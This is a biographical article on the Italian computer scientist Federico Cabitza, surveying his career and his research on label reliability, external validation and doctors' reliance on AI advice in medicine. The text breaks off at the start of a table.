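# Federico Cabitza: career and research in human-computer interaction and medical AI

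## Education, early work and university career

Federico Cabitza is an Italian computer scientist who studies AI systems that advise doctors and how their advice affects doctors' judgement. He is an associate professor at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Since 1 February 2026 he has also directed the Center for Digital Health and Wellbeing at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento (*AI becoming "normal"*, FBK Magazine, 2026). Readers outside Italy may know him from a short 2017 article in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, on the unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine, or from discussions of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. In Italy he is also known for a 2021 book on artificial intelligence he wrote with the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

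Cabitza's field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design such systems for them. He works mostly on decision support systems, which give advice to a person who makes the decision. One example is a program that marks a probable fracture on an X-ray for a radiologist to confirm or reject. Several of the hospitals he works with have IRCCS status, an Italian legal status for hospitals recognised for research as well as care. He has been formally affiliated with one of them, the IRCCS Ospedale Galeazzi-Sant'Ambrogio in Milan, since 2017.

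### Degrees, consulting and university posts

The fullest record of his career is FBK's *Curriculum Vitae of Federico Cabitza*, which he signed in August 2025. It is useful for dates, but he prepared it for an application and the praise of his work is his own.

Cabitza took his first degree, in computer engineering, at the Politecnico di Milano in April 2001. Marco Somalvico, a pioneer of AI and robotics in Italy, supervised his thesis, which dealt with integrating a reactive robotic agent, one that responds directly to sensor input, into a larger system of agents that deliberate before they act. *Bio*, a short biography on the website of MUDI Lab, which Cabitza now heads, describes the thesis as sub-symbolic AI, meaning AI that works without explicit symbols and rules. He did not continue in robotics. He had worked as a self-employed IT consultant since 1999, while still a student, and then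 became a founding partner of Svana, a small IT consultancy that also did audio recording and music production.

That period ended in 2003, when he won a three-year ministry scholarship for a doctorate in computer science at Milano-Bicocca. He defended his dissertation in January 2007 under Carla Simone, a specialist in how groups of people coordinate their work through technology. Research grants at the same department followed. From July 2008 to August 2011 he also worked part-time for Sysline, a software company, as a requirements engineer and senior analyst, the person who finds out what the future users of a system need and turns it into specifications. His projects there were hospital systems for the Humanitas group:

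- software for prescribing drugs and managing chemotherapy
- registers of medical devices in electrophysiology
- a digital record for an assisted reproduction unit
- a risk management system that logged adverse events, disputes and complaints

Before he got a permanent university post, he spent three years working in industry on the systems he was studying as an academic.

Italian universities have three main ranks, in ascending order: researcher (*ricercatore*), associate professor and full professor. Researchers also teach, and under the rules in force when Cabitza applied, they could hold the post permanently. The nearest English equivalent is a lecturer or assistant professor. Cabitza won the competition for a researcher's post at Milano-Bicocca in July 2011 and the selection for associate professor in May 2018. Candidates for either grade of professor must first obtain a national qualification,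 awarded by a committee in their discipline that assesses their record. The qualification allows them to compete for a post but does not guarantee one. Cabitza qualified for associate professor in 2017, in both computer science and information processing systems, and for full professor of computer science in July 2023. The 2023 qualification is valid until July 2035. His University of Milano-Bicocca staff page, *Cabitza Federico Antonio Niccolo' Amedeo*, still listed him as an associate professor in October 2026.

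### Coordination through webs of documents

His doctoral dissertation, *Cooperation Through Webs of Documental Artifacts*, belongs to computer-supported cooperative work, a branch of human-computer interaction. It starts from the fact that doctors and nurses on different shifts often cannot talk to each other, so they coordinate much of their work through what they write in the patient's record. During the hospital stay, this record is spread around the ward as separate sheets, each for one aspect of care, and several people use them at once. People consult it as one document only at discharge. The "web" of the title is this set of sheets that refer to one another.

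Cabitza and Simone (2007), in *…and do it the usual way*, studied two wards of the same teaching hospital, an internal medicine ward and a neonatal intensive care unit. They watched staff at work, interviewed some of them and then discussed mock-ups of possible software with them. They were most interested in the unwritten conventions that staff followed. In both wards, a doctor ordering a blood test could tick a box marked "urgent", but a new nurse could not tell from the form what the tick meant. In internal medicine it meant that the doctor wanted the results within half an hour, while in neonatal intensive care it meant immediately, without exception.

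Nurses in the neonatal unit often left out a baby's fluid intake, or gave only a rough figure, when the value was within the normal range. This saved time and let the next shift know that all was well. Colleagues had to take notes in pencil into account but treat them as provisional, and might read them as an invitation to check.

Cabitza and Simone call such habits conventions and distinguish them from business rules, which are constraints set by an organisation's management and built into the software by programmers. Staff follow a convention because it is useful to them, and change it when it no longer is. A business rule applies to the whole hospital, and changing it requires a programmer. The two can conflict. If an electronic form could not be closed until the nurse had entered every fluid value, the administration would get complete data, but the next shift would lose its signal. They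 therefore proposed leaving the official record system alone and adding a separate software layer on top, where a ward could record its own conventions and revise them later.

They named the framework WOAD, for "Web of Documental Artifacts". It uses if-then rules. A designer and the staff first describe a convention as a condition and the action or interpretation that colleagues expect when the condition holds. A second rule, with the same condition, sends a message to whoever is reading or writing the record. The message has a type (such as a reminder or an alert), a content, and a pointer to the data that triggered it. One case from the interviews shows why this might help. Low blood pressure is normal in a patient who has just had an operation, but if signs of anaemia also appear, it may indicate internal bleeding. A rule that combines the two can raise an alert when the signs of anaemia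 appear, whereas a simple check when the nurse recorded the blood pressure would have found nothing wrong.

WOAD's rules only show messages. They do not correct the record or force anyone through a sequence of steps, partly because the doctors and nurses thought automatic corrections unsuitable and possibly harmful, and asked for warnings they could overrule. Some ten years before AI became his main subject, Cabitza was thus already working on software that advises professionals and leaves the decision to them.

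The evidence for the framework itself is thin. Cabitza and Simone tried their rules on a prototype electronic record that a small local firm had built for the neonatal unit, but interoperability problems and hospital bureaucracy kept it from full deployment. They report informal sessions around mock-ups, which produced clear requirements and good discussions. The study could not show whether the messages would have improved care or only added to the noise on a busy ward. *Leveraging Coordinative Conventions to Promote Collaboration Awareness* (Cabitza, Simone and Sarini, 2009), a longer account of record-keeping conventions in two wards of an Italian hospital, set out the requirements for any system, paper or electronic, meant to support this kind of collaboration.

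### From records to knowledge, and the case against design

In *Remain faithful to the Earth!*, Cabitza (2011) used two design experiences in healthcare to argue for a lightweight, "artifact-centered" way of working out what users need. *Affording Mechanisms* (Cabitza and Simone, 2012) drew on hospital observations and prototypes to question the separation between systems that move information and tasks along in the right order and systems that "manage knowledge", usually by storing it. Software companies took this separation for granted, and organisations bought a different system for each purpose.

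The title plays on "affordance", a term from psychology for what an object allows or suggests a person do with it, as a handle suggests pulling. An affording mechanism consists of an artifact, such as a page of a patient record, and a set of if-then rules that change the artifact's affordances depending on the situation. For example, a field might stand out when a certain combination of values makes it important. The change is meant to prompt a competent person to recall what they already know. On this view, software contains no knowledge and can only set up the conditions in which people use their own.

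In 2014 Cabitza and Angela Locoro, then a researcher in his department, published *Made with Knowledge*, a review of the term "knowledge artifact", which had spread through several disciplines without a common meaning. The paper won a best paper award at a knowledge management conference that year. It collects 21 definitions and arranges them between two poles. At the "representational" pole, knowledge is a thing that one can extract from experts, encode and pass on, as in a formal database of medical concepts. At the "socially situated" pole, it exists only in practice, in what people do and say to each other around the object. On this second view, doctors work less from written guidelines than from "mindlines", internalised guidelines that they keep adjusting through experience and conversations with colleagues. Most real applications mix the two. Cabitza and Locoro put decision support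 systems near the representational end, and a good part of Cabitza's later research on medical AI concerns what goes wrong when a system treats expert opinion as a fixed object.

A second award in 2014, from the Italian chapter of the Association for Information Systems, went to a more polemical paper on "de-designing" the IT artifact. It argued against the belief that a good system begins as a model in a designer's head, which users then receive. Locoro and Cabitza (2014), in *Should the Culture of Participation inform a new Ethics of Design?*, made the related argument that IT designers should state their intentions so that others can ask whether they are acting responsibly. Cabitza, Locoro and Ravarini (2020), in *Trading off between control and autonomy*, give the fullest definition of "de-design", a word they coined for a range of approaches that play down design as a theoretical construct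 and let practice lead. They start from "wicked problems", in which each case is unique and nobody has complete information, so a solution that is optimal in theory can be useless on the ward. Locoro (2019), in *Reporting some marginal discourses to root a de-design approach in IS development*, blames the standard idea of the designer for a lasting divide between those who plan systems and those who work with them.

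An obvious objection is that someone still has to decide how a drug-prescribing system behaves, and that hospitals have good reasons to want some rules fixed and identical everywhere. The title of the 2020 article reflects this by referring to a trade-off. The article is a narrative review that gathers arguments from many fields and does not compare systems built in the two ways.

### The laboratory, teaching and the InXAID grant

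Around 2017 his subject changed. The author database CSAuthors lists papers from his first decade with titles about records, cooperation and communities of practice. The first title to mention machine learning dates from 2017, and by 2020 such titles dominate. A December 2025 copy of the database lists at least 167 papers from 2005 to 2024. The university's page, in a copy from October 2026, still gives "more than 150", clearly an old figure. The FBK curriculum vitae gives over 350 as of August 2025, with 8,410 citations on Google Scholar and 5,008 on Scopus, a more selective index. Without self-citations, the Scopus figure falls to 4,244. His h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of his papers have at least *h* citations each, was then 44 on Google Scholar and 34 on Scopus. Most of the differences come from what each service counts as a publication.

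Since December 2019, Cabitza has headed the MUDI (Modelling Uncertainty, Decisions and Interaction) laboratory at Milano-Bicocca, which includes both researchers who work on the mathematics of uncertain data and researchers who run experiments with users. It had 11 members in August 2025, including three tenured academics and four doctoral students. A June 2026 copy of the lab's *Team* page lists Davide Ciucci and Italo Zoppis as the other professors, and Andrea Campagner, Cabitza's former doctoral student and frequent co-author, as a postdoctoral researcher. Companies have funded some of the doctorates Cabitza supervised, and one of his students worked for the firm K-Tree during the doctorate. Since September 2021, he has also coordinated the Bicocca branch of the national laboratory on Informatics and Society, which a consortium of Italian universities runs to study the social and ethical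 aspects of digital technology.

His teaching changed along with his research. As a new researcher he taught algorithms, software engineering and knowledge management. In 2015–16 human-computer interaction became his regular undergraduate course. He has since added master's courses on information systems, human-AI interaction and decision support, some in degrees that Milano-Bicocca offers jointly with the universities of Milan and Pavia. In 2024–25 he taught 128 hours.

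His most substantial editorial post was at the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*, where he was an associate editor from 2021 to 2024. He oversaw submissions on machine learning and AI and, by his own count, handled more than 550 of them. He then moved to the journal's senior advisory board. He also sits on the editorial boards of *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction* and the *Journal of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, and has served since 2014 on the scientific committee of *Mondo Digitale*, the magazine of the Italian computing association.

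His main research grant as principal investigator is InXAID, short for "Interaction with eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in (medical) Decision Making". Explainable AI methods show users why a system gave its answer, for instance by highlighting the part of a scan that influenced it most. InXAID studies what doctors do with these explanations. Italy's research ministry selected the project in a 2022 call under the country's post-pandemic recovery plan. It granted €191,595 towards a total cost of €271,163 for 24 months, with a possible six-month extension. Silvana Quaglini of the University of Pavia leads the partner group. The grant also funds the doctorate of Caterina Fregosi, who has since run experiments with Cabitza on how far people trust AI systems whose answers sound confident.

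## Hospital partners, co-authors and research on medical data

Much of Cabitza's work on medical AI depends on the IRCCS Ospedale Galeazzi-Sant'Ambrogio, an orthopaedic hospital in Milan formerly called the IRCCS Istituto Ortopedico Galeazzi. According to his curriculum vitae at FBK, he began working with its scientific management in 2015, the year he joined Pedro Berjano's project to build a computerised register of spine patients. He has been formally affiliated with the hospital since 2017 and has co-directed its Medical Artificial Intelligence Laboratory since 2022. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (Balsano, Cabitza and colleagues, 2025), a position paper of the Italian Society of Internal Medicine, still lists Galeazzi among the affiliations. By June 2026, after his move to FBK, he gave only Milano-Bicocca and FBK as his affiliations in the editorial *Why almost all ML models for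 medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026).

### Partners and co-authors

Galeazzi had specialists who were willing to label hundreds of scans, and it kept registers of patients who had surgery there. Giuseppe Banfi, its scientific director, wrote a review of machine learning in orthopaedics with Cabitza in 2018, and a study in 2019 of whether patients' own reports in an electronic register were valid data. They later examined whether such reports could help decide which hip and knee replacement patients should follow a fast-track pathway. Luca Maria Sconfienza, a radiologist, worked with Cabitza on the quality of labels for scans. Cabitza's main partner at another Milan hospital, the IRCCS San Raffaele, is Anna Carobene, a specialist in laboratory medicine.

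Andrea Campagner is Cabitza's most frequent co-author in this line of research. Campagner took two computer science degrees at Milano-Bicocca, then worked for Link-Up, a start-up that advised hospitals on their data and funded the first part of Campagner's doctorate under Cabitza. Campagner's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a research post at Galeazzi starting in November 2022 and the doctorate in February 2023. Campagner has been a tenure-track assistant professor at Milano-Bicocca since 1 November 2025, though the MUDI laboratory's website was not promptly updated to show this.

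Campagner's thesis, which won the European Association for Artificial Intelligence's dissertation award for 2023, dealt with imprecise data and "cautious inference", in which a program may give several possible answers, or none, when the evidence does not single one out. In the joint papers, this mathematics provides a way to measure uncertainty and carry it through a calculation. Davide Ciucci, from the same laboratory, works with Campagner on the theory behind it, including rough sets, which describe a category by the cases that certainly belong to it and those that possibly do. Chiara Natali, another of Cabitza's doctoral students, has worked mainly on how people use AI advice, as has Fregosi.

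### How reliable are the labels?

Most diagnostic AI learns from examples. Doctors label each scan, for example as normal or abnormal, and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Developers then measure its accuracy on other scans that doctors have labelled the same way. This procedure assumes that the labels, known as the ground truth, are correct. In his first line of research on medical AI, Cabitza studies how often they are correct and how errors in them affect the reported accuracy.

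Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2020), in *The elephant in the machine*, start from estimates that medical experts are right in 80 to 90% of diagnostic tasks. The usual remedy is to ask several doctors and take the majority label. Suppose three doctors are each right 81% of the time and err independently. All three are right with probability 0.81³, or 0.531, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.81² × 0.19, or 0.374, so the majority label is right about 90.5% of the time. A program that matched every majority label would score 100% in testing but be wrong in about 9.5% of cases.

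If the three raters always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 81% of the time, no better than a single rater. Real doctors share some of their mistakes, because a faint or unusual lesion is hard for everyone.

The 81% comes from the paper's own experiment. Thirteen musculoskeletal radiologists labelled 417 knee MRI scans from MRNet, a public dataset from Stanford University, as normal or abnormal, and rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. Their mean accuracy against MRNet's labels was 81%, yet the majority was wrong in 61 cases, about 14%. If 13 raters of that accuracy had made their errors independently, the majority would have been wrong on only about two of the 417 scans. In 25 of the 61 cases, at least ten of the 13 radiologists chose the wrong label. Confidence wasn't much of a safeguard either, since 57% of the wrong labels came with high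 confidence ratings. The study took MRNet's labels as correct, so some of the 61 may be mistakes in MRNet, but that would also be a problem because many developers use the dataset.

*The elephant in the machine* proposes the weighted reliability score ϱ (rho) to measure how trustworthy a set of labels is. Older measures, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, count how often raters agree and subtract the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who always agreed on the wrong answer could therefore score very high. The new score also accounts for the raters' confidence and competence.

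The calculation begins with two raters, *i* and *j*, who have given a case the same label. Each has stated a confidence *c*, which the method reads as the probability that the rater made a real judgement and did not guess. If *p* is the probability of picking that label by guessing, the corrected confidence of rater *i* is

ĉᵢ = cᵢ / (cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × p)

and the probability that the agreement is genuine is ĉᵢ × ĉⱼ. For raters who disagree it is set at zero. If the raters' accuracies are *aᵢ* and *aⱼ*, the probability that their shared label is correct is

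P = aᵢaⱼ / (aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ))

The score for one case is the average of ĉᵢ × ĉⱼ × P over all pairs of raters, with pairs that disagree counted as zero. The score for the dataset is the average over all cases. For example, suppose two raters agree, each is 80% confident and 81% accurate, and there are two equally likely labels. Each rater's corrected confidence ĉ is 0.89, so the agreement is genuine with probability 0.79, and the probability P that the shared label is correct is 0.95. The score for this case is about 0.75, while simple agreement would give 1.

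For the 13 radiologists, ϱ was 0.58 when calculated from their accuracy against MRNet and 0.45 when calculated from accuracies estimated by the Rasch model. This model estimates the probability of a correct answer from the rater's ability and the difficulty of the case. The difference matters because developers who need ϱ usually have no reference labels and must use estimated accuracies. Alpha and kappa were both 0.63. All four values are below 0.667, the minimum that Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends for usable data.

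The paper also gives an example of how wrong labels can inflate a published result. A program that scores 98% against labels that are 85% correct has an actual accuracy of about 83%, the product of the two figures. This leaves out the cases where the program is right because it disagrees with a wrong label, but with only two possible labels, including them cannot raise the accuracy above 87%.

In *As if sand were stone* (2020), Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza used the same scans and the same number of radiologists to study data quality more broadly. They call the single final label for each case the "gold standard" and the full set of individual labels behind it the "diamond standard", because reducing the individual labels to one loses information. Besides ϱ, they propose a "degree of correspondence", which measures how similar two sets of patients are, and a "degree of fineness", which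 estimates the share of final labels that are correct.

They then formed every possible group of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 of the 13 radiologists and compared the estimates with the actual accuracy of each group's majority labels. Fineness had a correlation above 0.80 with actual accuracy. But it consistently overestimated accuracy, because the formula assumes that raters err independently and at a constant rate, so it is best read as an upper limit. The correlation for ϱ was weaker, at 0.46. Giving more weight to confident or accurate raters made no significant difference to the final labels. All the groups came from the same 13 people and overlapped heavily, so the correlations rest on less evidence than the number of groups suggests.

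### Keeping disagreement in the data

To avoid losing information in a majority vote, developers can keep all the votes. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) call this "data perspectivism" in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. A later version of the paper appeared in the 2023 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. In the weak form, developers collect many labels for each case but still reduce them to one, by a vote or a discussion. In the strong form, they keep every label through training or testing. The simplest way to do this is to include one copy of the case for each label. If seven of ten raters call a scan abnormal and three call it normal, the training data contain seven copies labelled abnormal and three labelled normal, and the program can learn that the label for similar scans is uncertain.

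The idea is easiest to accept for language. Whether a message counts as hate speech may depend on who reads it, and a majority vote can erase the view of the minority the message targets. Basile and colleagues extend the argument to medicine because doctors disagree too. They cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply, from recordings of brain activity. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

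But many medical questions have one right answer. A surgeon who looks inside a knee, for example, can find out whether a ligament is torn. If seven radiologists see a tear and three do not, one group is wrong. Basile and colleagues accept that some disagreement is error or inattention. They list as open problems how to separate it from real ambiguity and when this is possible at all. For a torn ligament, the case for keeping all the votes is practical, because a split vote indicates a hard scan. The stronger claim, that several labels may be legitimate, is more convincing for cancer grades, where the boundaries between categories are partly a convention among pathologists.

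Basile and colleagues cite two medical imaging studies in which programs classified more accurately when they learned individual doctors' labels along with the consensus. However, they suggest at least 12 raters for a decision between two labels, enough for a statistically significant majority, and few hospitals can spare 12 specialists to read the same scans. Programs are also harder to test when there is no single answer to test against.

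### Testing models at other hospitals

Even with sound labels, a model may not work on other patients. External validation is meant to check this by testing the model on data from places or periods other than those it was trained on. *Sharing reliable information worldwide*, a position paper by Pennestrì, Cabitza, Banfi and colleagues (2025), gives the example of two hospitals less than 20 kilometres apart. One is a large general hospital with whole wards for severely ill COVID-19 patients, and the other is an orthopaedic hospital whose COVID-19 patients came for surgery and also happened to be infected. A model trained at one may mislead doctors at the other. The paper also reports a search of PubMed, the medical literature database, which found 6,689 articles on machine learning and COVID-19. Only 124 of them mentioned external validation in the title or abstract.

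Cabitza's group had built such models itself. Swab tests for the virus were slow and laboratories could run short of reagents, while blood counts were quick, cheap and routine. The group's first study, by Brinati and colleagues, used blood results from 279 patients, 177 of them infected. Its models were 82 to 86% accurate and detected 92 to 95% of infections, according to the summary in *Semi-Supervised KPCA-Based Monitoring Techniques for Detecting COVID-19 Infection through Blood Tests*. A follow-up with 1,624 samples from San Raffaele had weaker results. *Deep forest model for diagnosing COVID-19 from routine blood tests* reports that its five models were 74 to 88% accurate and detected 70 to 89% of infections.

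Campagner, Carobene and Cabitza (2021), in *External validation of Machine Learning models for COVID-19 detection*, then tested six models on data from other hospitals. They had trained the models on the blood counts, age, sex and symptoms of 816 infected and 920 uninfected emergency patients from San Raffaele and Galeazzi. The test data came from Desio (163 infected and 174 uninfected patients) and Bergamo (104 and 145), which are 25 and 54 kilometres from San Raffaele. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average AUC was 0.95, and the best model detected 87.5% of infections and correctly identified 94% of uninfected patients.

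These results are suspiciously good. Models usually do worse on data from other hospitals, but these had averaged only 0.85 on data from their own. The choice of patients is one likely reason. The infected patients came from March and April 2020 and the uninfected ones from 2019, before the pandemic. This makes the negative labels unusually reliable, but it also means the models did not have to distinguish infected patients from others who arrived in the same weeks. The entry for COVID-like symptoms was also blank for about half the patients at each hospital, roughly the share who came from 2019, and positive for nearly all the rest, which may have made the task even easier.

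Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of being external*, offer a method for assessing external validation. It considers whether the new dataset is large enough and how similar it is to the training data, since good performance on near-identical patients is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere. They applied the method to a COVID-19 blood-test model on eight datasets from three continents. The average AUC was 0.84, and performance was moderately correlated with similarity (0.38). The difference from 0.95 cannot be attributed entirely to differences from the training data, because the two studies tested different sets of patients.

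*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, objects that external validation has become the de facto final test before a model goes into use, although patients and practices differ between hospitals and change over time. It proposes that each hospital repeatedly test a model on its own patients instead. Pennestrì and colleagues also want continuous monitoring, which they call "techno-vigilance" by analogy with the monitoring of drugs after approval. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen before a model goes into use. A hospital deciding whether to buy one needs some evidence from elsewhere, and a small hospital may not have enough labelled cases to run its own test.

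### Models that admit doubt

In 2025 Campagner, Cabitza and three co-authors published *Modeling Unknowns*. The summary in FBK's curriculum vitae calls it a vision for "uncertainty-aware" machine learning, in which developers build uncertainty into a model and show it to the doctor. One way to do this is conformal prediction, on which Campagner and Cabitza have published together. The program gives a list of possible diagnoses, long enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. When the list has four entries instead of one, the case is less clear and the doctor should look further. The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those used to set up the method, so validation is still needed.

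In the 2026 editorial, Cabitza and colleagues make the same points and ask leading journals to accept only studies that validate their models on large independent datasets and report their uncertainty. They call unreliable labels perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning, and criticise the habit of publishing accuracy to two or three decimal places without a margin of error. The title's claim that "almost all" medical models are wrong is a judgement from the literature, since the editorial includes no count.

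## Research on how doctors rely on AI advice

Cabitza's second line of research on medical AI is about what doctors do with a model's answer. Even a well-validated model helps patients only if doctors follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly. With advice from an AI program, the doctor corrects 10 of the 20 wrong diagnoses but also gives up 6 correct ones because the program gave a different one. This raises the total to 84. A hospital that looked only at this total would see a gain of 4 and overlook the 6 patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly without the program.

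Automation bias caused those six errors. Deskilling, the loss of a professional skill because a machine does part of the work, is a separate harm that these 100 cases cannot show. To measure it, the hospital would have to test the doctor again without the program after a year or two of use. A fall from 80 to 75 on comparable cases would suggest deskilling.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Judging it requires knowing how often the doctor had the chance to do either. Suppose the doctor initially got 80 of 100 cases right. The program was wrong in 12 of those 80 and right in 15 of the other 20, so it would have been right in 83 of the 100 cases on its own. The doctor rejected the wrong advice in 6 of the 12 cases and followed the right advice in 10 of the 15.

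### The 2017 JAMA article and its critics

In *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (2017), Cabitza and two doctors then at a research centre in Florence, Raffaele Rasoini and Gian Franco Gensini, raised four concerns about the technology. The first was that over-reliance would eventually reduce doctors' skills. The second was that doctors would lose sight of whatever the digital record leaves out, such as a patient's social situation. The third was that developers treat medical findings as certain when doctors often disagree about them, a problem Cabitza later took up in his work on labels. The fourth was that many models are "black boxes", whose reasoning neither doctors nor engineers can follow.

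Cabitza and his coauthors cited two experiments on over-reliance. In one, 50 people read mammograms, some of which a computer had marked. On difficult marked images, the more discriminating readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell by 14%. In the other, 30 internal medicine residents read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when the ECGs came with wrong computer diagnoses. Both experiments measured how people responded to a computer's output at the time, not whether they had become worse at working alone, so the warning about deskilling was an expectation.

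The example of missing context was a model that predicted the risk of death for 14,199 patients with pneumonia. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk. Their mortality was lower, at 5.4% against 11.3%, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, but the model had no information about that. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home could have sent away patients with asthma who needed intensive care. The researchers could trace the mistake because one of the models they were comparing had explicit rules.

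Two months later, in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine*, McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) accepted that the concerns were justified but argued that they were not specific to machine learning. They blamed poor study design and careless analysis. The four authors declared their affiliations, two with the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and two with the research consultancy Evidera, and readers can check their main points against the studies. The 14% fall concerned only six of the 50 mammogram readers, while the other 44 became better at detecting the easier cancers. In the ECG study, overall accuracy rose with computer support.

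The JAMA article should have mentioned these gains, but they do not cancel the harm, just as the ten corrected answers in the example above do not cancel the six spoiled ones. Hospitals also have to deal with the problem even though it isn't specific to machine learning. On the pneumonia case, McDonald and colleagues pointed out that methods exist for finding which variables drive a neural network's output, and in which direction. These methods could have revealed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but understanding why would still have required knowing about the intensive care admissions.

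The journal published its referees' reports with the reply by McDonald and colleagues. Referees from University College London approved the reply but objected that it did not explain how to prevent deskilling, or whether deskilling might be acceptable if results improved overall. Among other critics, Raamana (2017) argued in *Are physicians worried about computers machine learning their jobs* that the evidence did not support several of the article's alarming opinions. In a letter to JAMA, *Benefits and Risks of Machine Learning Decision Support System*, Licitra, Trama and Hosni (2017) suggested treating unintended consequences as opportunities to improve the methods.

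### Combining separate judgements

One way to limit automation bias is to have doctors judge each case before they see the program's answer, or without seeing it at all. These are interaction protocols, rules for who judges first, who sees whose opinion and how to combine human and machine judgements. In *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* (2021), Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza compared eight protocols for reading knee MRI scans. They drew on former chess champion Garry Kasparov's claim that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong machine, or even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

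Twelve radiologists labelled 427 scans from MRNet, a public dataset that Cabitza's group also used in its research on labels. The study excluded the most accurate and the least accurate radiologist as outliers, leaving ten. It then trained two models on the dataset's other 702 scans. The weaker model was right 81.72% of the time. The stronger one was right 84.54% of the time, more often than any of the ten radiologists.

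The teams existed only in the analysis. In the simplest protocol, one radiologist judged first and the weaker model second. If they disagreed, another radiologist's label decided the majority. Ten radiologists can fill the two human places in 90 ways, and the study averaged the results over all of them. In the "cautious" protocol, if the case seemed easy and the first two judges' confidence differed enough, the more confident judge decided. Otherwise, the protocol also used the third judge. Under the "OR rule", a scan counted as abnormal if either of two judges labeled it abnormal.

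| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 84.54% | 94.76% | 76.27% |
| Majority vote | 87.66% | 82.96% | 91.47% |
| Cautious protocol | 85.99% | 79.88% | 90.93% |
| OR rule | 81.29% | 95.18% | 70.04% |

The majority vote was more accurate than the stronger model because it had higher specificity, the share of healthy knees correctly called normal. It raised about 9 false alarms per 100 healthy knees, compared with the model's 24. But it missed about 17 of every 100 knees with a lesion, while the model missed 5. If these error rates stayed the same, the model alone would be more accurate wherever more than about 56% of scans were abnormal. The better choice also depends on how much worse a missed lesion is than a false alarm. For a dangerous disease, a hospital might prefer the OR rule, even though it has the lowest accuracy in the table.

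The study also split the radiologists into the five least accurate, who averaged 79.2%, and the five most accurate, who averaged 82.3%. With majority voting, teams of weaker readers reached 87.0% and teams of stronger readers 88.2%. Stronger readers reached only 83.8% under a protocol that let the more confident judge decide, so the choice of protocol made more difference than the choice of radiologists.

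Some of the gain comes from voting itself, since groups of radiologists without a model also did better than individuals. The radiologists never saw the model's answers, so the simulation cannot show how they would have reacted to them, or whether they would have read less carefully knowing that others would check their work. Cabitza and colleagues add that hospitals do not usually have two radiologists read knee scans independently, which is more typical of breast screening.

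Gommers and colleagues (2026) have since reported evidence from real patients in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The JAMA article had called for proof of better outcomes than usual care, and this trial comes much closer to that than a simulation can. But detection rates with AI in use do not measure changes in the radiologists' unaided skill.

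### Measuring what doctors do with advice

Cabitza's group ran experiments in which doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI program's answer and then made a final decision. The initial diagnosis, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, called "reliance patterns". In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) used these patterns to measure "technology dominance", an AI system's influence on human judgement. This influence can be harmful, as in automation bias, or beneficial, as in "algorithm appreciation", where right advice corrects a wrong answer. They illustrated the method with four medical case studies.

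Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. They calculate automation bias as

AB = log [ (S / (N − S)) / (K / (N − K)) ]

where S is the number of right answers that doctors gave up for wrong advice, K the number of right answers they kept against wrong advice, and N the number of all decisions. In the 100-case example, S and K are both 6, so AB is zero. A negative value means that doctors resisted wrong advice more often than they gave in to it. It does not mean that they were free of automation bias. A matching formula measures "self-anchoring bias", the tendency to stick to one's own wrong answer. It compares the wrong answers that doctors kept despite right advice with those they corrected.

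The pooled value was −1.83 for automation bias and +0.56 for self-anchoring bias. The paper's summary table gives −1.50 and +0.70, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but ignoring good advice appears to be the more common problem in both versions. When the program contradicted them, doctors kept their own answer 72% of the time. The paper also gives two figures for the gain in accuracy, 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results.

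*Calibrating Reliance* also proposes a score for appropriate reliance, which came out at 28%, and suggests treating anything below 30% as poor. The score is a share of all decisions, including the many in which doctor and program were both right from the start. Those count as successes only if the doctor's confidence rose, so a doctor who was already certain gets no credit for them. In the 100-case example, the program and the doctor's first answer differed in 27 cases. A doctor who handled all 27 perfectly would score 27%, plus any agreements in which confidence moved in the right direction. The score may be useful for comparing systems on similar cases, but a low value does not mean that doctors misused the advice in the remaining cases.

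The raw counts are more informative. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026), by Campagner, Cabitza and the University of Turin philosopher Vincenzo Crupi, gives them for seven clinical studies, including the six above. It examines when doctors and AI achieve synergy, meaning that doctors with AI do better than both the doctors alone and the AI alone. The two right-hand columns below are percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

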